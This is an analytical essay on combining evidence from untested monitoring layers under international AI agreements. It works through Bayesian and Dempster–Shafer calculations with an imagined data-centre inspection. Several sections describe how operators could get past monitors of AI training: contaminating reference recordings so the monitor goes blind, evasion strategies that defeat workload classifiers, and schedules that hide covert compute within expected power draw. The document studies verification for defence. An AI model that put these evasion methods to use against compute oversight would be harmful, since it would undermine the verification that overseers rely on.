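# Dempster–Shafer and Bayesian methods for combining evidence from untested monitoring layers

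## The problem, the two frameworks and a worked case

Bayesian inference and Dempster–Shafer theory are two methods for combining uncertain evidence from several sources into one judgement. Bayesian inference is older and much more widely used. It expresses uncertainty as ordinary probabilities, which are revised as evidence comes in. Dempster–Shafer theory dates from the 1960s and 1970s. Its users may leave part of their belief uncommitted, so support for a claim and support for its denial need not add up to one. Engineers often use it to merge readings from several sensors.

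Both methods apply to a practical problem in arms control and other agreements that need policing. An inspectorate watches a state or company through several monitoring layers, each an independent way of checking compliance, such as an electrical sensor or a round of staff interviews. Some layers signal a violation and others do not, and the inspectorate has to combine their reports. This would be routine if it knew how often each layer catches real violators. Under a new agreement nobody knows this, because the layers have never been tested on a party that was cheating and trying to hide it. The inspectorate must still reach a judgement that it can defend to the accused party.

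### Six proposed layers for AI agreements

Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) show the difficulty because almost all the monitoring equipment would be new. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out six layers for checking rules on large AI projects, those that use thousands of specialised chips for months. A typical rule might require a developer to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely.

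In one layer, called attestation, security features built into each chip at the factory would keep a signed record of the chip's work, which inspectors could compare with what the owner had declared. Two more layers use separate devices. Network taps log a sample of the data passing between chips, and analog sensors measure quantities such as power draw. If the chips draw more power than the declared work requires, some of their work may be undeclared. The remaining layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel and the parties' own intelligence agencies.

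Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". They say that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would provide redundancy. They also caution that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that the layers that use chips or attached devices will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances considerably. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear. The effectiveness of interviews, for instance, depends on how badly accomplices lie.

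Later work has not closed the gap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari reports that classifiers that identify AI training from power and network data have reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them on disguised workloads. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how well they would work on operators with something to hide, who are the ones an inspectorate worries about.

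The wider literature is at a similar stage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 candidate mechanisms by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists active concealment among the topics it does not investigate enough. A draft treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes research on AI verification as nascent. There is already more interest in using such methods than evidence to support them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) explores how far the two countries could cooperate on checking each other's commitments.

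### Alarms, silences and Bayes' rule

For the arithmetic, we can treat a layer as giving one of two reports, an alarm or silence. Its detection rate, d, is the probability of an alarm when there is a violation, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability of an alarm when there is none. Inspectors can estimate f by running the layer at sites where everyone accepts that nothing is wrong. They cannot estimate d that way, and nobody has observed d for an untested layer, meaning one that has never run against a real violator. Staged violations can fill only part of that gap.

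A report is evidence to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the report's probability under violation by its probability under compliance. The ratio is d/f for an alarm and (1 − d)/(1 − f) for a silence. If d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, an alarm has a ratio of 0.8/0.02 = 40, which is strong evidence of violation. A silence has a ratio of 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2, which is moderate evidence of compliance.

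Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 increases an alarm's ratio by only a tenth, but it makes a silence ten times as strong as evidence of compliance, because a violator's chance of going undetected falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. When false alarms are rare, the value of a silence depends almost entirely on d. Ignorance about d therefore matters most when the layers are silent, which is also when an inspectorate is most likely to feel reassured.

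Bayes' rule turns the ratios into a judgement. It starts from a prior, here the probability that the party is in violation before anyone has seen the reports. The rule is simplest in odds, that is, the probability of violation divided by the probability of compliance:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …

The posterior odds are the odds after the reports are in, and dividing them by one plus themselves converts them to a probability. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the layers are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the party is violating, one layer's report gives no further information about another's.

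### Belief functions and Dempster's rule

A Bayesian who has no idea whether a party is cheating still has to choose a prior. The usual choice is one half, the same prior used by someone with strong evidence that the chances are even. Critics of Bayesian methods have long considered this a defect, and the hope of fixing it was a major reason Dempster–Shafer theory became popular.

The theory began in statistics. In the 1960s Arthur Dempster of Harvard was working on the old problem of how to draw probabilities for an unknown quantity from data without first assigning it a prior. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, studied cases where we have probabilities for one question, but each answer to it only narrows a second question to a set of possibilities. This gives lower and upper probabilities for the second question instead of single ones.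 The paper also gave a rule for combining sources of information. Glenn Shafer, who took Dempster's course at Harvard in 1971, rebuilt the mathematics as a general theory of evidence, renamed the lower probabilities degrees of belief, and published *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that the opening chapters won the book its readers, partly by representing ignorance through "zero beliefs on both sides of a question". Jeff Barnett, a researcher at the aerospace company Northrop, named the theory Dempster–Shafer in 1981, when artificial intelligence researchers took it up.

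Advocates of Dempster–Shafer theory still promise that it lets users quantify ignorance. *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*, a practitioner's guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends the theory for this reason. A belief function can distinguish ignorance from even odds, which a single Bayesian probability of violation cannot do. But the guide overstates the difference when it says that Bayesian theory does not let users quantify ignorance at all, since a Bayesian can spread probability over the possible values of an unknown detection rate.

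A Dempster–Shafer analysis starts with a list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, called the frame, and assumes that exactly one of them is true. For an inspectorate, the frame can be as short as {violation, compliance}. A mass function then divides one unit of support, or mass, among sets of hypotheses in the frame. With two hypotheses, mass can go to violation, to compliance, or to the whole frame. Mass on the whole frame favours neither hypothesis and represents ignorance. Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, speaks of probabilities "for", "against" and "don't know", and treats a Bayesian analysis as the special case in which "don't know" is always zero.

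Belief and plausibility summarise the support for a hypothesis. Belief is the total mass on sets that imply the hypothesis. Plausibility is the total mass on sets that do not contradict it, which equals one minus the belief in its negation. If an analyst puts 0.3 on violation, 0.5 on compliance and 0.2 on the whole frame, violation has belief 0.3 and plausibility 0.5. An analyst with good reason to think the odds are even would put 0.5 on each hypothesis, so violation would have belief 0.5 and plausibility 0.5. An analyst who knew nothing would put all the mass on the whole frame, so violation would have belief 0 and plausibility 1. This last assignment is called the vacuous mass function.

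Dempster's rule combines the mass functions of two independent sources. Take every pair made up of one set from each source, multiply the two masses, and give the product to the intersection of the sets, meaning the hypotheses they share. Some pairs share none, as when one source supports violation and the other supports compliance. The products of all such pairs add up to the conflict mass, K. The rule discards K and rescales the rest so that the masses again sum to one:

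m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] ÷ (1 − K)

The rule works only if K is below one. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) states that the order of combination then makes no difference and that adding a vacuous mass function changes nothing. A layer that provides no information therefore does not affect the result.

In the conference talk *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) gives an example in which Betty tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. He puts the probability that she is reliable at 0.9. Her statement is true if she is reliable, but may be true or false if she is not. Her testimony therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of zero that none did, with the remaining 0.1 left on the whole frame. The zero means that Betty has given no reason to think that no limb fell, not that one certainly did.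 Sally, whom Shafer also rates at 0.9, then gives an independent report.

| Who is reliable | Probability | If both report a limb | If Betty reports a limb and Sally denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | limb fell | impossible |
| Betty only | 0.09 | limb fell | limb fell |
| Sally only | 0.09 | limb fell | no limb fell |
| Neither | 0.01 | undecided | undecided |

When the two agree, belief in the fallen limb is 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99. When they contradict each other, they cannot both be reliable, so K is 0.81. Dividing the remaining masses by 0.19 gives a belief of 9/19 (0.47) that a limb fell and 9/19 that none did, with 1/19 (0.05) on the whole frame. Few people would object to that result, though people have argued for decades about how the rule behaves in other cases of conflict.

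Besides the 0.9 probability that Betty is reliable, a Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability that a limb fell and an assumption about what Betty tends to say when she is unreliable. Suppose that an unreliable Betty would report a fallen limb half the time, whether or not one had fallen. Her statement then has probability 0.95 if a limb fell and 0.05 if none did, a likelihood ratio of 19. The resulting probability that a limb fell is 95% with an even prior and 16% with a prior of 1%. The Dempster–Shafer belief is 0.9 in both cases because the calculation uses no prior, although an analyst may add one as a further source. Whether leaving it out is a merit depends on whether anyone has grounds for a prior, and in this case inspecting the tree would provide some.

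The same talk applies both methods to the question of which part of Shafer's Kansas house was built first, the part with the concrete floor or the part with the oak floor. For the belief-function analysis, Shafer scored five items of evidence separately, giving 0.98 to a concrete footing under a partition and 0.08 to a neighbour's opinion. Dempster's rule produced a belief of 0.98 that the concrete part came first, and none of the remaining 0.02 supported the oak part. The Bayesian analysis needed a prior over seven possible histories of the building, which Shafer took from one of the five items because he had nothing better, and relative likelihoods for the other four. The slides also give 0.98 for this method, but the posterior probabilities they list add up to 0.9998 for the concrete part. Both analyses therefore favour the concrete part, but the belief-function result falls short of full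 support by about a hundred times as much as the Bayesian total. Shafer supplied all the inputs, and the comparison covers only one house.

### Three layers and one alarm

The running case is an imaginary inspection of a data centre whose owner may be training a prohibited model. The inspection relies on three monitoring layers. Chip attestation is silent because the signed records match the owner's declarations. A current sensor on the power supply raises an alarm because the chips are drawing more current than the declared work should need. Interviews with the staff turn up nothing, so that layer is silent too.

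| Layer | False-alarm rate f | Assumed detection rate d | Report | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | 0.01 | 0.9 | silence | 0.1/0.99 = 0.101 |
| Current sensor | 0.02 | 0.8 | alarm | 0.8/0.02 = 40 |
| Staff interviews | 0.10 | 0.5 | silence | 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 |

The three ratios multiply to 2.245. If the prior probability of violation is 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and the posterior odds are 0.0227. The first Bayesian answer is therefore a 2.2% probability of violation.

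Counting cases shows where that figure comes from. In 10,000 inspections, a 1% prior means 100 violators and 9,900 compliant parties. This exact pattern of reports would occur for 4% of the violators (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 4 parties, and for about 1.8% of the compliant parties (0.99 × 0.02 × 0.9), or about 176. Violators are therefore 4 of the about 180 parties with this pattern, or 2.2%.

The sensor's alarm alone would have raised the probability from 1% to 29%. The attestation layer's silence reverses most of that increase, because a layer with a detection rate of 0.9 would probably have caught a violator. The interviews lower the probability a little further. It would have been 99.5% if all three layers had alarmed and about 0.01% if all three had been silent. The result also depends on the prior, since the mixed reports of the running case raise a prior of 10% to 20% and a prior of 50%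 to 69%.

A 2.2% probability of non-compliance is a 97.8% probability of compliance. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a degree of confidence that a verifier might accept, so on these numbers an inspectorate could close the case with an alarm still unexplained.

This result depends on the three assumed detection rates, which nobody has measured. The 0.9 for attestation is a guess, and related technologies have a mixed record at best. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. If a determined violator could fool the attestation layer half the time, its detection rate would be 0.5, and the probability of violation would rise from 2.2% to 10%. If the layer alarmed no more often for violators than for anyone else, its silence would be worthless as evidence and the probability would be 18%. A lower detection rate for the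 sensor would instead reduce the probability of violation. Below a rate of about 0.36, the three reports together count in favour of compliance, even though one of them is an alarm.

The false-alarm rates are also assumptions. Ansari notes that no published study quantifies false positives when monitors infer AI training from power use, so the sensor's 0.02 is only a convenient figure. Inspectors could measure this rate, unlike the 0.8 beside it, at cooperative sites before an agreement took effect.

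The calculation also assumes that the layers are independent, here and wherever the case recurs. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A state skilled enough to fool the chips may also be good at coaching its staff. Silence from one layer would then tend to accompany silence from the other among violators, making the two together weaker evidence of compliance than independence implies. But tampering with chips takes people, and Baker and colleagues expect the personnel layers to catch some of those efforts. That would make silence from both layers rarer among violators, and so stronger evidence of compliance.

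Neither framework removes the difficulty. In Shafer's talk, Betty and Sally both report hearing a burglar, but both may have heard a dog. Because they share this possible error, Dempster's rule cannot combine their reports directly. The analyst has to treat the dog as a separate question, with its own evidence, and then combine the remaining evidence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least has machinery for deciding whether data are independent, whereas Dempster's rule relies on intuition alone. Shafer replied that Bayesian conditioning needs the same kind of intuitive judgement, because the analyst must decide whether to use the machinery at all. For an inspectorate, Shafer's reply seems right. A formal definition of independence gives it something precise to check, but it cannot check whether violators' reports are independent until it has some.

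## What can be learned about a layer that has never met a violator

The inspectorate can precisely estimate a layer's false-alarm rate, f, but not its detection rate, d, from clean sessions, in which the layer runs at a site that everyone accepts as compliant. Until the inspectorate encounters a real violation, it can learn about d only by staging violations, reasoning from the layer's engineering or asking experts.

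### What clean sessions reveal

A layer with false-alarm rate f has probability (1 − f)ⁿ of staying silent through n independent clean sessions. If it does stay silent, any value of f that puts this probability below 5% is hard to reconcile with the record. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on f of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the running case, the inspectorate would need about 150 silent sessions to show that the current sensor's false-alarm rate is at most 0.02, and about 300 to show that chip attestation's is at most 0.01.

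A Bayesian calculation can also handle sessions that produce alarms. If every value of f starts out equally probable, then after k alarms in n sessions the posterior for f is a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 150 silent sessions the mean is 0.7% and the 95% upper limit is 2.0%, the same limit that the rule of three gives. Three alarms in the 150 sessions would raise the mean to 2.6%. Both calculations are reliable only to the extent that the clean sites resemble the sites the layer will later watch.

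The likelihood is the probability of the data for given values of the unknowns. For k alarms in n clean sessions, in a given order, it is

L(d, f) = fᵏ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The detection rate d does not appear, because it describes what a layer does during a violation and none of the sessions contained one. A layer with d = 0.99 and a layer with d = 0 would produce this record with the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the analyst's distribution for d unchanged, as long as the prior treats d and f as independent.

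If the prior links a layer's false-alarm rate to its detection rate, a record with no alarms can be evidence against the layer. Suppose the analyst thinks that the sensor either works, with a false-alarm rate of f = 0.02 per session, or is dead and cannot alarm. A working sensor would have about a 5% chance of staying silent through 150 clean sessions, while a dead one would certainly stay silent. The silent record is therefore about 20 times as likely if the sensor is dead.

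Once the agreement is in force, nobody knows which sessions are clean. If a share π of them involve violations, the probability of an alarm is πd + (1 − π)f. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* uses the same formula for diagnoses of schizophrenia in medical databases. Here d appears, but only multiplied by π. A layer that catches every violation when 1% of sessions involve one will alarm about as often as a layer that catches a tenth of violations when 10% of sessions involve one, so counting alarms cannot distinguish the two cases.

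### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Medical researchers often have to assess a test when there is no perfect test to compare it with. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can be enough. The researcher applies both to everyone in two populations where the disease is unequally common. If θ is the share of people who have the disease, the probability that both tests are positive is

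θ d₁d₂ + (1 − θ) f₁f₂

Similar expressions cover the other three combinations of results. Each population gives three independent frequencies, since the four must add up to one. Two populations therefore give six, enough to solve for the six unknowns: two detection rates, two false-alarm rates and two values of θ. The method assumes that the tests err independently among the ill and among the healthy, and that each test performs equally well in both populations.

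Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated, without knowing who was ill, that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study had given both tests to 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and found similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

These methods are called latent-class models because each person's true class is hidden. Walter and Irwig (1988) reviewed them in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* and showed that one population is enough with three tests, since there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. In their example, three readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening around the lungs. The model estimated that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases.

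An inspectorate with three layers cannot do the same if nobody is cheating, even though it has seven frequencies to work with. The formulas multiply every detection rate by θ, so all three drop out when θ is zero, and the seven frequencies carry information only about the three false-alarm rates. Hui and Walter identify a case in which some of the unknowns have infinitely many solutions, and two populations with no violators are an instance of it.

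A few violators would not help much either. The model estimated that about 90 asbestos workers were affected, and its miss rates still had standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. An arms control agreement with 90 violations would probably collapse before anyone could estimate the miss rates. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, estimates that 50,000 samples would determine a detection rate of 70% only to within about five percentage points.

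### A monitor that failed silently

An experiment from November 2026 shows how little can be learned from a clean record. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. In the test scenario, a hypothetical operator has declared that the chip will only run a small language model for users or sit idle, and training a model is prohibited. Inspectors control the probe, while the operator controls the software.

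Kimpson's monitor needs no examples of prohibited work. Kimpson used one set of recordings of declared work to fit a model that scores each five-second stretch of current by how much it differs from that work. Kimpson then used a second set of such recordings to choose the threshold, a score that only 5% of the stretches in that set exceeded. The monitor raises an alarm when three out of five successive, overlapping stretches score above the threshold.

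On the test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training among the declared work. The monitor detected all 188 that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of three seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one alarm.

Kimpson then repeated the test with a faulty reference. The first set of recordings now showed the chip only while it was generating text, but the second also included idle time. Because the model was fitted without idle recordings, it gave the idle stretches high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The hidden training no longer scored high enough to reach the threshold.

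| | Complete reference | Faulty reference |
|---|---|---|
| Staged episodes detected | 188 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Alarms in 8.8 hours of declared work | 1 | 0 |
| Undisguised training flagged | 100% | 0.17% |

The blind monitor thus had a slightly better record on declared work than the working one. An inspectorate that saw only that record would have had no reason to suspect it. Such a fault does not require a dishonest operator, since inspectors could forget to record one kind of permitted work. They would notice some omissions at once. For example, when Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

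The last row of the table gives the result of a positive control, in which the inspectors run work they know is prohibited and see whether the monitor flags it. The control is decisive here because the working monitor is almost 600 times as likely as the blind one to flag the stretch.

But a monitor can pass this control and still miss disguised training. Kimpson also contaminated the threshold recordings with a small amount of training, as a dishonest operator might. The threshold rose just enough to hide one of the disguised training runs completely, while the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The monitor was then almost equally likely to pass the control whether or not it could detect the hidden run, so passing was almost no evidence that it could. Kimpson concludes that a control has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work would. Inspectors should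 also witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. In a side test, a monitor using a short reference recorded in a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

By the rule of three, 188 detections without a miss put the miss rate below about 1.6% for episodes like these. But the episodes were all of one kind, on one chip running one small model, and Kimpson did not adapt them to the monitor. The false-alarm rate is uncertain even though there was only one alarm in 8.8 hours, because the chip was busy for only 0.475 of those hours. With no alarms while it was busy, the rate under those conditions could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. More recording would reduce that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about how often the monitor would detect an operator using a different method.

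### Staged violations

Staging violations is the most direct way to learn about d, and two other studies from 2026 did so with more varied disguises. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to identify training from readings that chips report about themselves, such as power and temperature. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of evasion and retrained their classifier on each new batch. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall and caught every evasion it had already seen. The average fell to 92% for families kept out of its training data, and to between 43% and 87% for evasions designed by someone who could inspect the classifier. All these figures assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings, and preventing that would take protected hardware that does not yet exist.

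Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by using an external current probe, again on a single chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy when nobody was hiding anything. They then staged four evasion strategies and tested the classifier on each after training it on the other three. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model being trained. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98%, but they wrote it after seeing the fourth strategy succeed, so the 48% to 88% range better indicates how the system would handle a strategy its designers had not anticipated.

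A staged trial measures the detection probability d only for the violations its testers thought of. A large number of runs can give a false sense of precision, because a thousand runs of one evasion provide little information about another. Averaging over evasions is also misleading, because a real violator will not choose one at random, and a violator who can rehearse in private will pick whichever works best. If false alarms are rare, silence from a layer with d = 0.95 reduces the odds of violation by a factor of about 20. But if d is 0.43 against the evasion the violator picked, the same silence reduces the odds by less than half.

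There is a reasonable argument for setting d above the worst staged result. Rahman and Tajdari regard an operator with a copy of the classifier as a disaster scenario, not the normal one. Hiding also slows training, by between 28% and 69% for Gargiulo and Kulp's four strategies, and a violator in a hurry might accept a higher risk of detection to avoid the slowdown. How far above that result to set d depends on the violator's resources and patience, which no trial measures.

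It is also unclear whether results from one setting carry over to another. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their data and applied them to the new recordings. The classifier trained without evasions completely missed one hidden run. The one trained with evasions detected it, but also mistook every stretch of declared prompt-reading, a routine part of running a language model, for training. An inspectorate could not have predicted either failure from the original results.

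Where real trials are impractical, researchers can simulate them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modelled a power meter on a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method caught at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight hiding strategies escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used it. In small-scale training, this strategy also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result. Kimpson and colleagues state that their evidence is synthetic. The 87% applies to their model of a data centre, which includes their guesses about how much power ordinary AI services draw from moment to moment.

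### Engineering arguments and expert estimates

Sometimes the design of a layer settles part of the question without a trial. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would take a digital fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later pick records at random and demand the original data. If a share p of the records is false, the probability that k random checks include at least one false record is

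1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Inspectors who check 3,200 randomly chosen records have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. They can calculate this without any experience of violators, because the probability comes from how they choose the records.

The arithmetic behind the 96% is sound, but it assumes that all traffic passes through the device and that inspectors can recognise a false record when they check it. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of recognising false records to other work, and nobody has yet built the device. If there were a one-in-five chance that the operator had another way to get data out, d could not exceed 0.8, however many records the inspectors checked.

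Engineering can also show what a layer will miss. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much hidden computing an operator could run without making total energy use look suspicious. The energy needed per operation varies widely, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy than expected and use the rest for something else. From measurements on one type of chip, they calculated that a power meter alone may fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that hides at least 0.41 of capacity. If inspectors can impose extra conditions, such as re-running the declared work themselves, the upper limit falls from 1.16 to 0.059.

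The 0.41 result is firmer than most estimates of d because it includes an example of a violation that this test would miss. When hidden work is done in that way, a test of total energy use detects it at a rate no higher than the false-alarm rate. This does not show that every power-based layer would fail, since the detection methods described earlier look for patterns in the current and ignore the total.

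If neither trials nor engineering can supply a number, an inspectorate can ask experts, but it should choose them carefully. Johnston and Warner wrote *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* as members of a team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States whose job is breaking security devices. They consider an attempt to defeat a device the best test of it, and treat its developers' confidence as a warning sign. After studying hundreds of seals meant to reveal tampering, they concluded that most could be defeated easily. Their paper lists 25 signs of security that only looks effective, including a reliance on multiple layers and the lack of any examination by someone with a hacker's mentality.

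The list reflects their own judgement, and they concede that others might score a device differently. Their main point is still persuasive, because developers seldom try to defeat their own work. A successful attack is also stronger evidence than a failed one. If an assessor fools the device, d is low against that attack, but a failure may only mean that the assessor was less skilled or less well funded than a state.

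Expert estimates of d are also weak because experience will rarely prove them wrong. In a review of methods for showing that cattle are free of a disease, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out that an outbreak may occur once and go undetected, and that this is compatible with any detection rate below one. An inspectorate can allow for its doubts by discounting the layer's reports or by spreading a prior over d, but both require a judgement about how far to trust the expert.

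### How veterinarians claim that a disease is absent

Animal-health authorities regularly face the inspectorate's problem of inferring from a lack of detections that something is absent. Countries that want to export livestock have to show that their herds are free of certain infections. Martin, Cameron and Greiner published the standard method for this in 2007. Meletis and colleagues describe it as the current reference method for complex surveillance systems. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, a European assessment of that country's claim that its risk of the sheep disease scrapie is negligible, takes the same approach and acknowledges that absolute proof of freedom from disease is impossible.

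The analyst first chooses a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that the system should be able to detect. Next comes a scenario tree, which sets out the steps that lead from an infected animal to a positive result. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives u, the chance of detecting one infected animal. If the design prevalence is P and a surveillance component covers n animals, the component's detection rate is

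S = 1 − (1 − P × u)ⁿ

For example, with P = 1%, u = 0.5 and 600 animals, S is 95%. Independent components combine in the same way, since the system misses the infection only if all of them do:

S(system) = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the population is free of infection after a period with no detections. If q is the prior probability that the infection is present, this probability is (1 − q)/(1 − q × S), where S is now the sensitivity of the whole system. *Combining information from surveys of several species* used this method to merge surveys of up to five animal populations into one estimate of whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a parasitic tapeworm.

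For the three layers of the running case, with assumed detection rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, S(system) would be 0.99. But the method assumes that every final result is negative and that the system produces no false positives, so it does not yet apply to the running case, where one layer has alarmed. Veterinarians make the second assumption true by retesting each positive animal until they have confirmed the infection or ruled it out, rather than weighing the positive result against the negative ones. An inspectorate that did the same would have to explain the sensor's alarm before doing the calculation.

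Polio in Nigeria provided a rare test of the method against real events. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* to the 23 months from August 2014 in which the country found no wild poliovirus. Nigeria had two layers of surveillance. Doctors reported children with sudden paralysis, and laboratories tested wastewater. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and wastewater sampling covered few people, so together the layers had a 5% to 9% chance per month of detecting the virus at the design prevalence.

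Weak evidence still builds up. If the monthly detection rate is 7%, each silent month multiplies the odds of infection by 0.93, and 23 silent months multiply them by 0.19. Starting from even odds, that gives an 84% probability of freedom from infection, while Nightingale and colleagues' full model gives 85%, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 90%. In July 2016 the virus reappeared in the north-eastern state of Borno, and genetic analysis suggested that it had been circulating there unnoticed. For the next silent period, the model gives a 98% probability of freedom by August 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped.

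Nightingale and colleagues consider both results consistent with what happened. That is fair, since an 85% probability allows for the virus returning, but two outcomes cannot show that 85% was a better estimate than 70% or 95%. An earlier model, using data up to March 2015, gave a probability of over 99% that a case would appear by the end of that year if the virus was still present. None appeared until the following July, so that model probably overestimated the detection rate.

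The virus survived where surveillance was weakest, in parts of Borno cut off by conflict, yet the number of paralysis reports stayed above the official target in most districts. The conflict could have weakened both layers at once, in which case treating them as independent would overstate their combined detection rate. With a design prevalence of one infection per 10,000 people instead of one per 100,000, the model would have given a high probability of freedom by mid-2015, a year before the virus reappeared.

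An inspectorate could adopt several of these practices, such as stating how large a violation its layers are supposed to catch and breaking d down into steps that it can examine one at a time. Its estimates would be much poorer than those for polio, where researchers know from real infections how often the virus causes paralysis and how often laboratories find it in a sample. A violator, unlike a virus, might also study the monitoring system and deliberately move to where it is weak.

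## Expressing unknown reliability with belief functions

An inspectorate that cannot measure a layer's detection rate still has to decide how far to rely on the layer's report. Belief functions let it keep part of the support the report provides and assign the rest to the whole frame, where it favours neither violation nor compliance. The simplest method needs one number per layer. More detailed methods also require information about how a layer behaves when it fails, or whether its reliability depends on what the inspected party is doing.

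### Shafer's discounting

Shafer's 1976 book introduced the basic operation, called discounting. The analyst chooses a reliability r between 0 and 1, keeps that share of every mass, and moves the remainder to the whole frame:

m′(A) = r × m(A), for every set A smaller than the whole frame

m′(whole frame) = r × m(whole frame) + (1 − r)

The report is unchanged when r = 1, but when r = 0 all its mass goes to the whole frame. The report is then vacuous, so the layer does not affect the result.

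Shafer justified the operation by intuition, and Philippe Smets later derived it from a simple model, described in *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006). In this model, the analyst adopts the source's mass function if the source is reliable and learns nothing from the source if it is unreliable. Here r is the analyst's degree of belief that the source is reliable. An unreliable source in this sense may still be right. A lecture by Pichon (2019), *Information correction and fusion using belief functions*, gives the example of a broken watch, which is useless because nobody can tell from it whether the time it shows is correct.

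### Discounting the three layers

In the running case, attestation's silence gives compliance a mass of 0.899, the interviews' silence gives it 0.444, and the sensor's alarm gives violation a mass of 0.975. The rest of each layer's mass goes to the whole frame. These masses match the likelihood ratios calculated earlier, so they don't account for uncertainty in the assumed detection rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8.

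Combining the two silences leaves 0.101 × 0.556 = 0.056 on the whole frame and 0.944 on compliance. Adding the alarm gives these products:

- violation: 0.056 × 0.975 = 0.0547
- compliance: 0.944 × 0.025 = 0.0236
- whole frame: 0.056 × 0.025 = 0.0014
- conflict: 0.944 × 0.975 = 0.920

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other three products by their total, 0.080. Belief in violation is then 0.69 and its plausibility is 0.70. The Bayesian calculation gave 2.2%, mainly because it started from a 1% prior and the Dempster–Shafer calculation has no prior.

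Discounting can move the result almost anywhere:

| Reliability r | Conflict K | Belief in violation | Plausibility of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all three layers | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 for the sensor, 1 for the others | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 for the sensor, 1 for the others | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0 for the sensor, 1 for the others | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 for the sensor, 0.5 for the others | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
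| 0.5 for all three layers | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 0 for all three layers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

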